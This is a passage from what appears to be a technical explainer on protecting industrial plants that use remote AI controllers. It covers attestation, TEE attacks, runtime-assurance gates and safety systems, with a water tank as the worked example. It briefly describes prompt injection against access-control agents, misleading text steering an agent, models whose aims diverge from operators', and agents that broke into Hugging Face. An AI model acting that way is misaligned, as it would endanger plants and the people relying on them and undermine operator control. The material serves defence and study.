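| 10 | 0.4 on average | About 620 |

An error rate of 5% means 500 wrong decisions in 10,000 requests only if half the requests are bad. A working plant would receive mostly good requests, so most of the errors would be wrong refusals. The tank's AI takes about five weeks to send 10,000 requests, and about 18 good ones would be refused each day. If only 10 of the 10,000 were bad, about 1.5% of refusals would be justified, and operators might well stop investigating them.

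The average of 0.4 is also a concern, because an attacker can try again. If each bad request had an independent 3.75% chance of success, 19 attempts would give the attacker a better than even chance. If repeating a request produces the same answer each time, the attacker can vary it. With 3 errors in 80, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 11%.

Roy and colleagues also ran an ordinary program that applied the same policies as fixed rules. It made no mistakes and took 0.7 milliseconds per request, while the agents took 46 to 134 seconds. The rules probably had an advantage, because the researchers built the bad requests from clear signs of trouble, such as failed logins and outdated software. The researchers argue that agents can explain their decisions, adapt faster to new policies and respond to threats that no rule covers. They did not test agents against such threats,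 although handling them would be the best reason to use agents.

The agents ran on ordinary processors and handled roughly one request every two minutes, enough for two tanks like the hypothetical one but not three. Better hardware would make them faster but not necessarily more accurate.

Under this design, a compromised agent should be able to block access but not grant it alone. That may be enough for an office database, but wrongly blocking a command at a plant can do harm. When the system refuses a request, it also revokes the requester's certificate and isolates its session, so one mistake could shut out a legitimate controller until someone restored its access. Walid Dimachkie of Appgate, a company that sells access controls, warns in MeriTalk against such automatic responses because they might interrupt a service such as a military base's clean water supply.

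The study did not test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model reads. The agents read the details of each request, so the request itself could carry the attack. A fixed rule that checks whether a number exceeds 12 is not vulnerable to this. It would be safer to let fixed rules make the decisions and have agents explain refusals to operators and draft rules for people to review. An agent's mistake would then waste staff time but would not directly move a pump.

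### Combining zero trust with isolation

Owners can combine physical isolation, which limits who can reach the plant, with zero trust, which limits what they can do once they reach it. A data diode that only lets data out of the plant blocks all incoming commands on its link, but it does nothing about a contractor's laptop inside the plant. An enforcement point could refuse the laptop's commands, but it depends on software that may have flaws, whereas the diode's one-way flow doesn't depend on software.

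At the tank, readings could leave through a data diode, and commands could enter by a separate path with an enforcement point. The safety instrumented system could have no network connection. An intruder would then have far fewer ways to do harm than on an open two-way link, although the tank would not be air-gapped.

A plant that runs its AI inside a strict air gap can use zero trust if the identity records, policy server and logs are on site. This rules out some products. CISA notes that most tools for detecting attacks on individual computers need a connection to their maker's servers, which isolated plants often prohibit. Keeping the identity, policy and logging services on site would also help a normally connected plant with planned isolation.

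The combination of access rules and a data diode is weaker if one person controls both. An administrator who can rewrite the rules and rewire the diode can undo both protections, and so can anyone who bribes or deceives that administrator. The owner should give the two jobs to different people.

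## What can hardware prove about an AI controller?

A gateway can refuse commands from the AI's server until the server proves which software it started with. The proof has to begin with the first instructions the server runs, because an intruder who controls those can falsify every later check.

### Secure boot and measured boot

With secure boot, each program checks the signature on the next one before starting it, and startup halts if a signature is missing or invalid. An old version with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so it passes unless the owner has specifically blocked it. Measured boot records exactly what each program is before it runs, but doesn't block any. A plant can use both, so that unsigned programs never start and the owner can tell which signed ones did.

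The record consists of hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short value, 256 bits long in the common SHA-256, that works as a fingerprint. Trusted Computing Group's *Overview of TCG Technologies for Device Identification and Attestation* (2024), from an industry standards body, describes how a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), usually a separate security chip, stores them. Software cannot write a value of its choice into the TPM's record. It can only submit a new hash, and the TPM then applies the rule

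new record = H(old record || H(component)),

where H is the hash function and || joins two values end to end. If an AI server loads a bootloader, then a runtime (the program that runs the model) and then the model file, the record starts at zero and becomes

R₁ = H(0 || H(bootloader)),
R₂ = H(R₁ || H(runtime)),
R₃ = H(R₂ || H(model)).

In a toy version of the rule, the bootloader's hash is 12, the runtime's is 35 and the model's is 58. Each update to the record multiplies the old value by 31, adds the component's hash and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97.

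| What the server loads | Record after the first component | After the second | After the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| The approved software in the approved order | 12 | 19 | 65 |
| The same, but one changed weight gives the model a hash of 7 | 12 | 19 | 14 |
| The approved software, but the runtime before the bootloader | 35 | 30 | 18 |

Changing one weight out of billions gives the model file a different hash, so the final record no longer matches. In the toy version, an intruder could repair the record by loading a fourth file with a hash of 19, which would change the record from 14 back to 65. With SHA-256, finding such a file would take around 2²⁵⁶ attempts, far more than any computer could make. Malicious software can therefore add to the record but cannot erase the evidence that it loaded.

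The final record doesn't show which component changed, so the server also keeps a log of the individual hashes. Anyone can recompute the record from the log and compare the two. Neither the record nor the log shows whether a changed weight matters. A plant that retrains its model every day, as Luo's team did in the building tests, would need a new approved value every day. A TPM has several registers for these records, and giving the model its own register keeps the daily change from affecting the others.

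A measured boot that stops at the operating system proves nothing about the model. The owner should ask whether the measurements also cover the model file, its settings and any standing instructions given to a language model, because all of these affect what the AI does.

Nothing can check the component that makes the first measurement. The Trusted Computing Group calls it the root of trust for measurement and acknowledges it is rarely a single part. On many processors, the internal microcode and the memory controller have to work before the server can measure anything, so the owner has to trust those too.

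### How a gateway can refuse an unattested server

The usual reference for remote attestation is RFC 9334, a document from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. In it, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023), in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, define the roles and messages but no wire protocol. One of their use cases is a device connected to dangerous equipment that accepts commands only from requesters that comply with policy. At the hypothetical water tank, this could work as follows:

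1. The verifier, a computer that judges evidence, sends the AI server a fresh random number.
2. The server's TPM signs the number together with its records, using a key that never leaves the chip.
3. The verifier checks the signature, recomputes the records from the log and compares the hashes with approved values.
4. If everything matches, the verifier signs a credential that names the server's command key and expires after ten minutes.
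5. The gateway in front of the PLC accepts a pump speed only with a valid credential and a signature from the key it names.

If the server can't produce a credential, the gateway drops its commands and the PLC falls back on its local rule, as it does when the policy server fails.

Birkholz and colleagues call this arrangement the passport model because the server carries its credential to the gateway. In their background-check model, the gateway forwards the server's evidence to the verifier and waits for the result. The passport model probably suits a plant better, because the AI can keep working through a brief outage of the verifier. But the server could restart with different software before its credential expires. At one command every five minutes, that software could send the tank about two commands under a ten-minute credential.

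The verifier must also identify the machine it is checking. A certificate from the manufacturer shows that a chip is genuine, but an attacker can buy a genuine chip too. Birkholz and colleagues therefore warn against granting access based on the manufacturer's certificate alone when the owner wants to admit particular devices.

A large AI model may run on several graphics processors (GPUs), each with its own firmware, and evidence about the server's main processor alone reveals little about the GPUs. A server rented in a cloud may offer only a virtual TPM, which is software that imitates a TPM chip. The Trusted Computing Group notes that a virtual TPM does not necessarily have a hardware root of trust beneath it.

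### New signatures on old measurements

The random number proves that the signature is recent, but the measurements may be much older. If the AI server last started 90 days ago, today's signature covers a 90-day-old hash of the model. If an intruder has altered the running program in memory since then, the server will still pass today's check and tomorrow's, and shortening the credential's life won't prevent this.

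Restarting the server forces a new set of measurements. A weekly restart causes little disruption at the tank because the PLC can run the pumps meanwhile. It removes an intruder whose code exists only in memory, but not the flaw that let the intruder in. Some systems also measure files during operation, which helps only if the intruder has not taken over the program that measures them.

### Attestation for small devices

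A TPM adds cost and takes up space, and a PLC or a sensor may have no room for one. The Trusted Computing Group designed the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) for such devices. It starts from a secret s₀ that the manufacturer places in the chip. At startup the engine computes

s₁ = H(s₀ || H(first program)),

hands s₁ to the first program and hides s₀ behind a hardware latch until the next restart. The first program measures the second, computes s₂ from s₁ in the same way, erases s₁ and so on. Each program derives its keys from its secret and signs a certificate for the next, which leaves a chain that a verifier can trace back to the manufacturer.

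If malware replaces the first program, s₁ changes and so does every key that depends on it, so the PLC can no longer sign with its old keys. The method relies on each program erasing its secret properly. On some devices the engine can also receive updates, and the Trusted Computing Group points out that these are not reflected in the result, so the owner has to trust them.

A third design, Measurement and Attestation RootS (MARS), puts a reduced set of TPM functions inside a larger chip. It includes registers that connect to sensors and sign their readings, which would make it harder for malicious software to change a correct level reading of 4.5 metres to 3.8. The signature protects a reading only after it reaches the register, so if the sensor has drifted or someone has tampered with it, MARS signs the wrong number.

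### Trusted execution environments

A TPM cannot stop a cloud company's administrators from reading or changing a program's memory after startup. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected part of a processor that encrypts its memory and keeps out even the computer's operating system. It can also sign a statement that it ran the code the customer wanted (Schneier on Security, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, 2025). Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines, and NVIDIA's Confidential Computing extends the protection to GPUs, which run large models.

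A TEE could keep a remote AI controller's trained model and the plant's readings secret. The owner could store the model encrypted and release the key only after the server passes attestation.

Researchers published several physical attacks on TEEs in 2025. KU Leuven reported that its team's attack, Battering RAM, extracted sensitive information from protected servers using a module that cost less than 50 euros and limited physical access to the motherboard. Battering RAM and a second attack, WireTap, worked only on an older type of memory. TEE.fail, published in October, works on the current type, but the attacker needs access to the server's memory hardware and control of its operating system.

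Earlier work had estimated that the equipment for such an attack would cost about $170,000. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand parts. They extracted an Intel attestation key from a machine with a fully trusted, up-to-date status, which let them sign false evidence without any TEE protection. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running GPU workloads unprotected, and presented another computer's NVIDIA evidence as their own. According to SecurityWeek, NVIDIA's scheme was vulnerable because it relies on the processor's TEE as its trust anchor.

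Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) announcement repeats the company's position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue mitigations. The flaw is also hard to repair because, as Intel has indicated, an update cannot change how current processors encrypt memory. The manufacturers' position is reasonable for a server in a building that its user trusts, but less helpful to a customer who bought a TEE to avoid trusting the cloud company. Chuang and colleagues suggest verifying a server's location or accepting only specific processors in secure buildings. An operator who keeps the AI server in a locked room at the plant has much less to fear from these attacks than one who rents a server.

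Locking the room that holds a server doesn't stop software attacks on it. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack that lets a malicious cloud host read and change the memory of virtual machines that AMD's SEV-SNP is supposed to protect. The host can also forge attestation reports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*. Another project, TDXRay, tracks which parts of memory a protected Intel virtual machine uses. AMD's *TDXRay* notice classifies the techniques as known and outside AMD's threat model, and reports no new vulnerability in the company's products.

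For the tank, forged evidence is worse than leaked data, because an intruder could use it to obtain a credential to command the pumps.

### Recovery and open designs

A failed check shows that a device's firmware, its built-in low-level software, has changed, but does not repair it. NIST's guidelines for firmware, Special Publication 800-193 (2018), are based on protecting it from unauthorised changes, detecting any that occur, and restoring a sound version. The device typically keeps a copy that ordinary software cannot overwrite, and restores it when a check fails.

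Automatic recovery suits the AI server better than the PLC, because the PLC can run the tank while the server restarts. Restarting the PLC during a hazardous process may do more damage than the altered firmware would have done in the next hour, so operators should choose when to restart it. The backup can also be out of date. Restoring a 2026 copy in 2032 would bring back every flaw the manufacturer had fixed since.

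Some malware prevents a device from restarting so that it can't receive updates. Birkholz and colleagues describe a countermeasure called a watchdog, a protected timer that forces a restart unless it regularly receives fresh, favourable attestation results. The watchdog would also restart a healthy server whenever the verifier that issues those results was down, which is tolerable only where local fallback works.

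Most roots of trust are proprietary, so buyers depend on the manufacturer's account of what is inside. OpenTitan is an open-source design for a complete security chip. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started, is an open design for a root of trust that chip makers build into larger processors. Outside experts can inspect both designs for mistakes. A buyer still can't easily confirm that a chip matches the published design, and a water company is unlikely to have staff with the skills to check.

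### Fingerprints in the silicon

A chip can also derive its key from its own irregularities instead of storing it. Every chip differs slightly from the others, and a physically unclonable function (PUF) turns these differences into a number. In a PUF that uses static memory, each memory cell tends to settle at 0 or 1 when the power comes on, depending on tiny mismatches between its transistors. The cell's address is the input, and its starting value is the output. When the chip is off, it holds no stored key for a thief to read.

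Some cells in a physically unclonable function return different values from one startup to the next. *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi, 2026) lists temperature, voltage and ageing among the causes. If a key uses 256 cells and each flips with probability 5%, all of them are correct in only about two of every million startups (0.95²⁵⁶), so the key needs error correction. With 15 cells for each bit of the key and a majority vote, the key fails about once in 21,000 startups. If ageing raises the flip rate to 10%, it fails about once in 116.

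These flip rates are invented, but they show why a short laboratory test is weak evidence for a PLC that has to last 20 years. More encouragingly, most cells in one study that Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi cite kept stable values across a wide temperature range. Stronger error correction can compensate for ageing if the designers allow for it in advance.

The survey also discusses binding an AI model to a PUF, so that the model works only on the intended chip. A stolen copy would then be useless elsewhere, but the plant also couldn't move the model to a spare server after a breakdown unless it had prepared the spare beforehand.

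### What a plant can buy today

| Technology | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| TPM with measured boot | Widely deployed in computers; measuring the model file may need extra work |
| TEEs on processors and GPUs | In commercial use, with physical attacks that the manufacturers do not plan to fix |
| DICE | Published specifications; the newest attestation architecture is a draft |
| OpenTitan and Caliptra | Published designs; OpenTitan chips exist |
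| PUFs | Static-memory versions exist in commercial chips; many newer materials are still in laboratories |
| AI models bound to a PUF | Mainly a research proposal |
| A PLC gateway that demands attestation from an AI | A use case in RFC 9334; the owner would probably have to assemble it from separate products |

The standards are also incomplete. Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Attestation Architecture* (2026), issued in July for public review, states that it should not be used to design products. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* include a common wrapper for attestation messages that was still a draft in late 2025. Without settled formats, one company's gateway may not be able to interpret evidence from another company's server.

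### What attestation cannot establish

Attestation shows that the server loaded the approved model, but not that the model's decisions are safe. Its value therefore depends on how well the model was tested before approval. For example, OpenAI had deliberately set up the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so checking their model files would presumably have found nothing wrong.

Proving that the software is unchanged also guarantees less about an AI agent's behaviour than about a conventional controller's. A language model's behaviour depends on the text it reads, and some agents keep notes or write programs that they use later. A misleading maintenance report could therefore change what the agent does without changing any measured file. The guarantee is stronger for an AI controller that has fixed weights and reads only numbers.

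The owner has to trust whoever makes the chips and holds the keys. If a factory generates a device's key outside the device and copies it in, anyone who keeps a second copy can impersonate the device. Generating the key inside the chip reduces this risk, but the factory must still certify the right key. Whoever signs the list of approved values has as much power as the chip maker, because adding a malicious model's hash to the list would get that model approved.

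Equipment can also stay in use after its cryptography stops being secure. TPM 1.2 chips built their records with an older hash function, SHA-1. In 2017, researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. A PLC installed in 2026 could still be running in 2046, and by then quantum computers may be able to forge the signatures that most devices now use. Replacing the algorithm may be impossible if the first program the device runs is in permanent memory. DICE can use shared secrets instead of public-key signatures, and the secrets should resist quantum computers better. But the verifier then needs each device's secret, and anyone who stole them could forge evidence for every device in the plant.

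### Attestation inside an air gap

An air-gapped plant can perform every step of attestation on site. The AI server, the verifier and the gateway exchange messages over the internal network, and the verifier can run on the gateway itself. When a device arrives, staff record its public key over a direct cable. Birkholz and colleagues note that owners may want to vouch for their own devices in this way rather than trust everything from one manufacturer. Recording the keys also prevents an attacker from opening the gateway with a key stolen from another company's server.

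The information behind these decisions still has to come from somewhere. Staff need to carry in at least the following items.

| Item | When it changes | If the plant's copy is out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Approved hashes | With every new program or model | The verifier rejects the new software |
| Lists of revoked keys | When someone steals or retires a key | The verifier keeps accepting the revoked key |
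| Manufacturers' certificates | With new devices or renewals | The verifier can't recognise a genuine device |

If staff bring in the revocation list once a month, the verifier will keep accepting a stolen key for an average of about 15 days after its maker revokes it, and for 30 at worst. In an emergency, someone could telephone the control room and have an operator block the key by hand. The list may also expire, so the owner should decide beforehand whether the verifier then refuses every server or raises an alarm and continues with the old list. Refusing is safer if there is a reliable local fallback.

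An approved SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes long, usually written as 64 characters, so it can be sent on paper. If the supplier sends the model on a memory stick and the hash in a separate letter, the operator can detect a swapped stick by comparing hashes, unless the thief also altered the letter. This protects the model in transit but not against a compromised supplier.

If the plant retrains its model on site, the approved hashes must also come from there. A training server that approves its own models would also approve a corrupted one, so a person or a separate machine should test each new model and sign its hash. If the plant retrains daily, staff may start signing hashes without checking the models.

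The plant's most important key is the one that certifies the verifier. Staff need it only when they replace the verifier or its key, so it can stay in a safe, on a device that never connects even to the internal network. Splitting the key among five people, so that any three can use it together, guards against theft and absence. If each person is available 80% of the time, at least three of the five are available 94% of the time, but all five are available only 33% of the time.

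An isolated plant can't get the time from the internet, and an intruder who sets a clock back can make an expired credential work again. Evidence that includes a random number from the verifier avoids this problem, because the verifier records when it sent the number. The gateway can use its own timer to enforce a credential's ten-minute limit.

If the plant adds an outward data diode so that a supplier can check its devices, the supplier cannot send a random number in. The devices would have to sign the time instead, and Birkholz and colleagues point to a draft protocol for this one-way attestation. The supplier could then warn the plant by telephone about an altered PLC.

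## What stops a harmful command that arrives by a permitted route?

A command can do harm even when the remote AI controller that sent it has proved its identity, passed attestation and requested a pump speed from the permitted list. The AI may be wrong, perhaps because it has never encountered a sudden stop in demand when a water main closes. Someone may have manipulated the data it reads, so that it fills a tank that is already nearly full. Or its aims may differ from the operator's, as when a model trained to save money keeps too little water in reserve.

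The same defence works in all three cases. A simpler system at the plant calculates what the command would do to the water and blocks it if the result could be unsafe. This local gate does not need to determine why the AI sent a bad command.

*A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026) describes a laboratory that works this way. A language model writes control programs for a trapped-ion experiment, and a filter checks each call before it reaches the hardware. The designers assumed that the model might make mistakes or read misleading text in a log, so the filter does not rely on the model's cooperation. It guarantees that the equipment stays within limits, such as a cap on radio-frequency power, but not that the experiment makes sense. A gate at the hypothetical water tank would have the same limitation. An AI could hold the tank at 220 m³ without breaking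 any limit, but if the pumps stopped, the tank would reach its low limit in 12 minutes.

### Why the check needs the state of the plant

The text of a command is often not enough to tell whether it is safe. Opening an inlet valve is sensible when a tank is 50% full and dangerous when it is 96% full. In *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026) tested whether language models could tell such cases apart. They wrote 15 pairs, each with one command and two plant states that required opposite answers, and gave them to four models with 7 to 24 billion parameters. A model got credit for a pair only if both answers were right.

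Without the plant's state, the two prompts in each pair were identical, so no model could reliably tell them apart, even with the safety rules. One model allowed every command and another refused every command. With the state, the four models got 0, 4, 11 and 13 of the 15 pairs right. A program that applied the rules directly got all 15, but this was guaranteed because the expected answers came from the same rules.

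The models were small, the test was tiny and the state values were always correct, so the scores are weak evidence of how larger models would perform in a real plant. But a filter that reads only the text cannot do this job, however good its model is. As with access decisions, a fixed rule is safer wherever engineers can write one.

### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers were working on this problem long before language models. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture so that they could change control software while a system was running (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998, *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture*). Lui Sha set out the broader principle in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001). Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the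 features of the other.

Sorting a list is an easy example. Suppose a company has a fast sorting program that hasn't been proved correct and a slow one that has. The company runs the fast program, checks that the output contains the same items in the right order, and uses the slow program if the check fails. The final list is always correct, even if the fast program makes mistakes. A plant is harder to protect because nobody can undo a command once it has made a tank overflow, so the check has to happen while recovery is still possible.

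*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) lists three components: an untrusted high-performance controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that decides which one is in control. At the tank, these would be the remote AI, the PLC's own rule for running the pumps, and the gate. Engineers have to design the switching rule separately for each system.

The rule depends on R, the set of states from which the backup can still keep the plant within its limits. The monitor accepts a command only if it predicts that the plant will stay within its limits while the command lasts and will still be in R when it ends. If the monitor refuses, the backup takes over at once, and the plant is already in R because the previous command passed the same test. The plant therefore stays within its limits whatever sequence of commands the AI sends. This holds only if the plant starts in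 R, the sensors are accurate, the prediction is right and the backup works.

Engineers call this family of methods runtime assurance. *GURU* (2026) cites its use in flight control and spacecraft. Runtime assurance complements testing, because no test programme can anticipate everything a learned controller will encounter, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out. It also makes the AI easier to replace, since the safety argument does not depend on which model sends the commands.

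### The gate at the tank

Suppose the tank holds 880 m³ and the AI asks for full speed. The pumps would add 250 m³ an hour while the town uses 100, so the volume would rise by 2.5 m³ a minute. The command lasts 5 minutes, and the backup may need another 4 to stop the pumps. If the pumps run at full speed until the end of those 4 minutes, the tank reaches

880 + 2.5 × (5 + 4) = 902.5 m³.

This is above the high limit of 900 m³, so the gate blocks the command. It must block any full-speed command when the volume is above 900 − 22.5 = 877.5 m³.

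The threshold changes with the speed and with the demand that engineers assume.

| Requested speed | Highest safe volume if the town keeps using 100 m³ an hour | Highest safe volume if demand could stop |
|---|---|---|
| 15 (full speed) | 877.5 m³ | 862.5 m³ |
| 12 | 885 m³ | 870 m³ |
| 9 | 892.5 m³ | 877.5 m³ |
| 6 | 900 m³ | 885 m³ |

The last column applies if a closed main could cut the town off. The low limit needs a similar calculation. If the pumps take 4 minutes to start, the gate must not leave them off when the tank holds less than 215 m³.

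The gate can accept more commands if engineers understand the backup better. If they could prove that the pumps slow down evenly over the 4 minutes, the tank would gain at most 3 m³ during the shutdown instead of 10, and full speed would be safe up to 884.5 m³. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) identify this as a general limit of Simplex in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, since Simplex can permit only what engineers have certified the backup to recover from. Their design has several backups and chooses the best one for the current conditions. It stayed safe when they injected faults in path-following tests for mobile robots.

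The main alternative is a safety filter, which corrects a dangerous command instead of handing control to a backup. Jäger and colleagues note that such filters can chatter, or switch rapidly back and forth. At the tank, chattering would wear out the pumps.

### When the level sensor is wrong

The gate bases its prediction on the level sensor, which can be wrong. If the tank contains 890 m³ but the sensor reads 870, the gate predicts 892.5 m³ and accepts full speed. The true volume could then reach 912.5 m³ before the backup stops the pumps. If the sensor is stuck at 870, the gate accepts the same command every five minutes and the tank overflows after 44 minutes. The PLC's own rule won't prevent this if it uses the same sensor.

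Engineers can allow for a known error. If the sensor may be wrong by up to 10 m³, the gate should refuse full speed above 867.5 m³ instead of 877.5. Detecting a stuck or falsified reading requires a second source, such as flow meters. If they show 250 m³ an hour entering and 100 leaving, the tank must gain 12.5 m³ in five minutes, so a level reading that does not change is wrong. CISA also suggests training staff to check an AI's output against other sensors and their own senses.

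Some sensors are reliable only in part of their range. *Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes a language-model agent at a real plant that dries air for industrial dry rooms. The plant mostly operates below about 5% relative humidity, where its humidity sensors are unreliable, so its rules give priority to the dew-point sensors. A gate that relied on the humidity sensors would check most commands against unreliable readings.

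### Safety instrumented systems and interlocks

A gate is ordinary software on an ordinary network, so a hazardous plant needs another layer behind it. A safety instrumented system ignores commands and responds to the state of the process, regardless of who or what caused the danger. Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017) explains that the safety system's actuators usually prevent the normal control system from continuing, because continuing would add to the danger. The safety system's outputs can also move to a safe position if its processors fail or lose power.

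The simplest protection of this kind is a hardwired interlock, which has no program. At the tank, a float switch set at 950 m³ could cut power to the pumps through a relay. Nobody can move the float over a network, and a false reading from the level sensor does not affect it. But the float can stick, and a technician can bypass the relay with a piece of wire.

Engineers rate safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). For functions needed no more than once a year, the international standard IEC 61508 defines the levels by the average probability that a function fails when needed.

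| Level | Probability of failure when needed |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

The rating covers the whole function, from the sensor to the actuator, and depends on how often staff test it. A stuck float stays stuck until someone notices. If hidden faults occur at a rate of λ a year and staff test the function every T years, the average probability of failure is roughly

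λT / 2.

With λ = 0.01 and a test every year, this is 0.005, or 1 in 200, which falls within SIL 2. If staff test only every four years, it rises to 1 in 50, and the function drops to SIL 1.

The standard also sets requirements for how manufacturers develop the software, because failure rates do not account for design mistakes. CISA warns that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards of critical infrastructure, which is a good reason to keep them out of this layer.

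### When both layers fail together

Suppose the AI sends two commands a year that could cause an accident. The gate fails to stop 1 in 10 of them, and the safety system fails 1 time in 200. If the failures are independent, the expected number of accidents is

2 × 1/10 × 1/200 = 0.001 a year,

or one in a thousand years.

Now suppose that in 5% of cases an intruder has disabled both layers before the command arrives. The rate becomes

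2 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 1/10 × 1/200) ≈ 0.1 a year,

or one accident in ten years. Almost all of the risk now comes from the 5%, so a better safety system hardly helps. If it failed only 1 time in 2,000, the figure would still be about 0.1. Reducing the 5% to 0.1% would lower it to 0.003. All of these inputs are invented. But an intruder who sends a harmful command has every reason to disable whatever might stop it, so an owner can't assume independence during an attack.

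Common-cause failure, in which one event defeats several layers, can happen without an intruder. Frost can block two sensors on the same night, and one technician can calibrate both wrongly. Identical copies of a program also contain the same mistakes. *GURU* reports that these software faults are the main common-cause concern in digital control of nuclear plants, and that the established defence is to design the layers differently from one another. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that faults in learned AI components are often correlated too. A second copy of the same model is therefore a poor check on the first, and a float switch is a much better one because it has almost nothing in common with a neural network.

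### Triton

Attackers have already targeted a safety instrumented system. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* describes an indictment over a 2017 attack on a refinery outside the United States. The indictment alleges that an employee of a Russian defence research institute and others installed malware called Triton, or Trisis, on the refinery's safety system. It also alleges that they designed the malware to stop the system from working while the plant appeared to run normally, but that it instead caused a fault and the safety system shut the refinery down twice.

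The targeted product, Triconex, has three processors that run the same program and vote on every output. If one processor's output differs from the other two, the system removes that processor from service. Voting protects against a hardware error in one processor, but not against malware that replaces the program on all three.

A physical key switch on the controller could have prevented changes to its program, but someone had left it in the "program" position, according to Dragos. Many sites also put the safety system on the same network as the ordinary controls, which saves wiring and lets both use the same sensor data. An intruder on that network can then reach the safety system directly. Owners can instead use a read-only firewall, a data diode or a completely separate network, but a separate network prevents them from using the safety sensors for everyday control.

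The shutdowns were a better outcome than an explosion, and Dragos points out that a system can be compromised and remain safe if it still fails safe. But an attacker who only wants to stop a plant may not need to do more. Operators who no longer trust their safety system will probably cut or stop production while they investigate.

### Tests with learned controllers

*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) tested a gate on the commands of a language model that supervised a simulated distillation column, which separates a liquid mixture by boiling it. The model chose new purity targets every five minutes. Before each target took effect, the gate copied the state of the column, simulated the next 30 minutes and checked the result against nine limits. If the simulation broke a limit, the gate kept the last target it had accepted.

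The model sometimes adopted the column's disturbed state as its new target instead of returning to the specification. At one operating point, this happened in 6 of 10 runs. The gate reduced the 95th percentile of accumulated purity error there from 11.46 to 0.774.

In the main test, the gate blocked 590 of 1,839 proposals. In 318 of these cases it replaced a target that departed from the specification, and in 221 the target already matched the specification and the gate replaced it with the same target. The other 51 blocks ended the run because there was no earlier target to return to. Fifty of those came from a single operating point, where every run failed at the first step. The required purity there lay exactly on a safety limit, so the gate counted even tiny normal fluctuations as violations and made that part of the plant's range unusable, although the plant behaved well there.

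The gate also missed the start of the drift because each early step looked safe for the next 30 minutes, and only the whole series was dangerous. By the time the gate intervened, the last accepted target had also drifted, and in one case the gate rejected the model's attempt to return to the specification. In a small follow-up test, adding one line to the model's instructions prevented the drift in all ten runs.

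Limits on cumulative change address drift more directly. At the plant in *Narrow and Deep*, every command passes through the same fixed checks, which limit the size of each step, the change per hour and the cumulative change, and require a wait between changes. Another check is whether a person has recently changed a setting, presumably so that the agent does not override an operator.

Rosenthal's results come from a preprint by one independent researcher. The gate's predictions were unusually accurate because it used a copy of the simulated plant, whereas a real plant never quite matches its simulation. It is also unclear whether the language model was worth using. When the column had to recover from a disturbance, a conventional predictive controller had about a tenth of the ungated model's near-worst error. The language model did better only when the column started away from its target,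 where its error was 2.8 times smaller.

Other researchers train the safety filter itself. In simulations reported in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one learned filter left the system unsafe in 9.56% of time steps, while the proposed design had no observed violations. A test without violations is weaker assurance than a guarantee. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), a filter that used a learned estimate of danger reduced violations by a simulated car but could not rule them out. Another filter, based on the fact that the car is safe once it has stopped, had no violations.

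Calculating the safe region exactly was impractical for the car, because the method does not scale beyond six continuous variables and the car's readings had more than 40. The tank's gate fits on one line because it tracks only the volume.

### Plants with no obvious safe state

A car can usually stop, but many systems have no state they can safely stay in. Even the tank's pumps can stay off for only four hours when it holds 600 m³, and a town fighting a fire may need them sooner. An aircraft's backup program has to keep the plane flying, avoid other aircraft and reach a runway. It is therefore much more complex than the tank's, and engineers have to show that it works in every condition where it might take over.

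In a power grid, disconnecting equipment to protect it can overload the equipment that remains. Suppose three lines share 240 MW equally and each can carry 100 MW. If one fails, the other two must carry 120 MW each. A local rule that disconnects overloaded lines would then remove those as well and cause a blackout. The operator may have to cut off some customers to keep power on for the rest, and a gate on a single line cannot make that choice.

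*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) simulated a small grid after a line failure. The table shows average results from runs of up to 200 time steps.

| Controller | Steps survived | Peak line load, as a share of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller alone | 50 | 121% |
| With a shield that tests each action one step ahead | 158 | 114% |
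| With a shield and a separate layer for longer-term choices | 200 | 85% |

The shield alone did not keep the lines within their limits. According to the paper's appendix, the shield replaced each rejected action with no action, which does not relieve a line already overloaded. The evidence is weak, because the paper still contains placeholder text from a draft, and on a larger grid the learned controller survived all 200 steps without a shield. But it plausibly shows why "refuse and do nothing" is a poor default for a grid.

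### Safe commands that do harm together

A gate at one site cannot detect harm that arises only from the combined actions of several sites. Suppose three towns fill their tanks from one source that supplies 600 m³ an hour. Each town's gate accepts a command to pump at full speed because that town's tank has enough room. Together the pumps would need 750 m³ an hour to run at full speed, so the pressure in the shared main falls.

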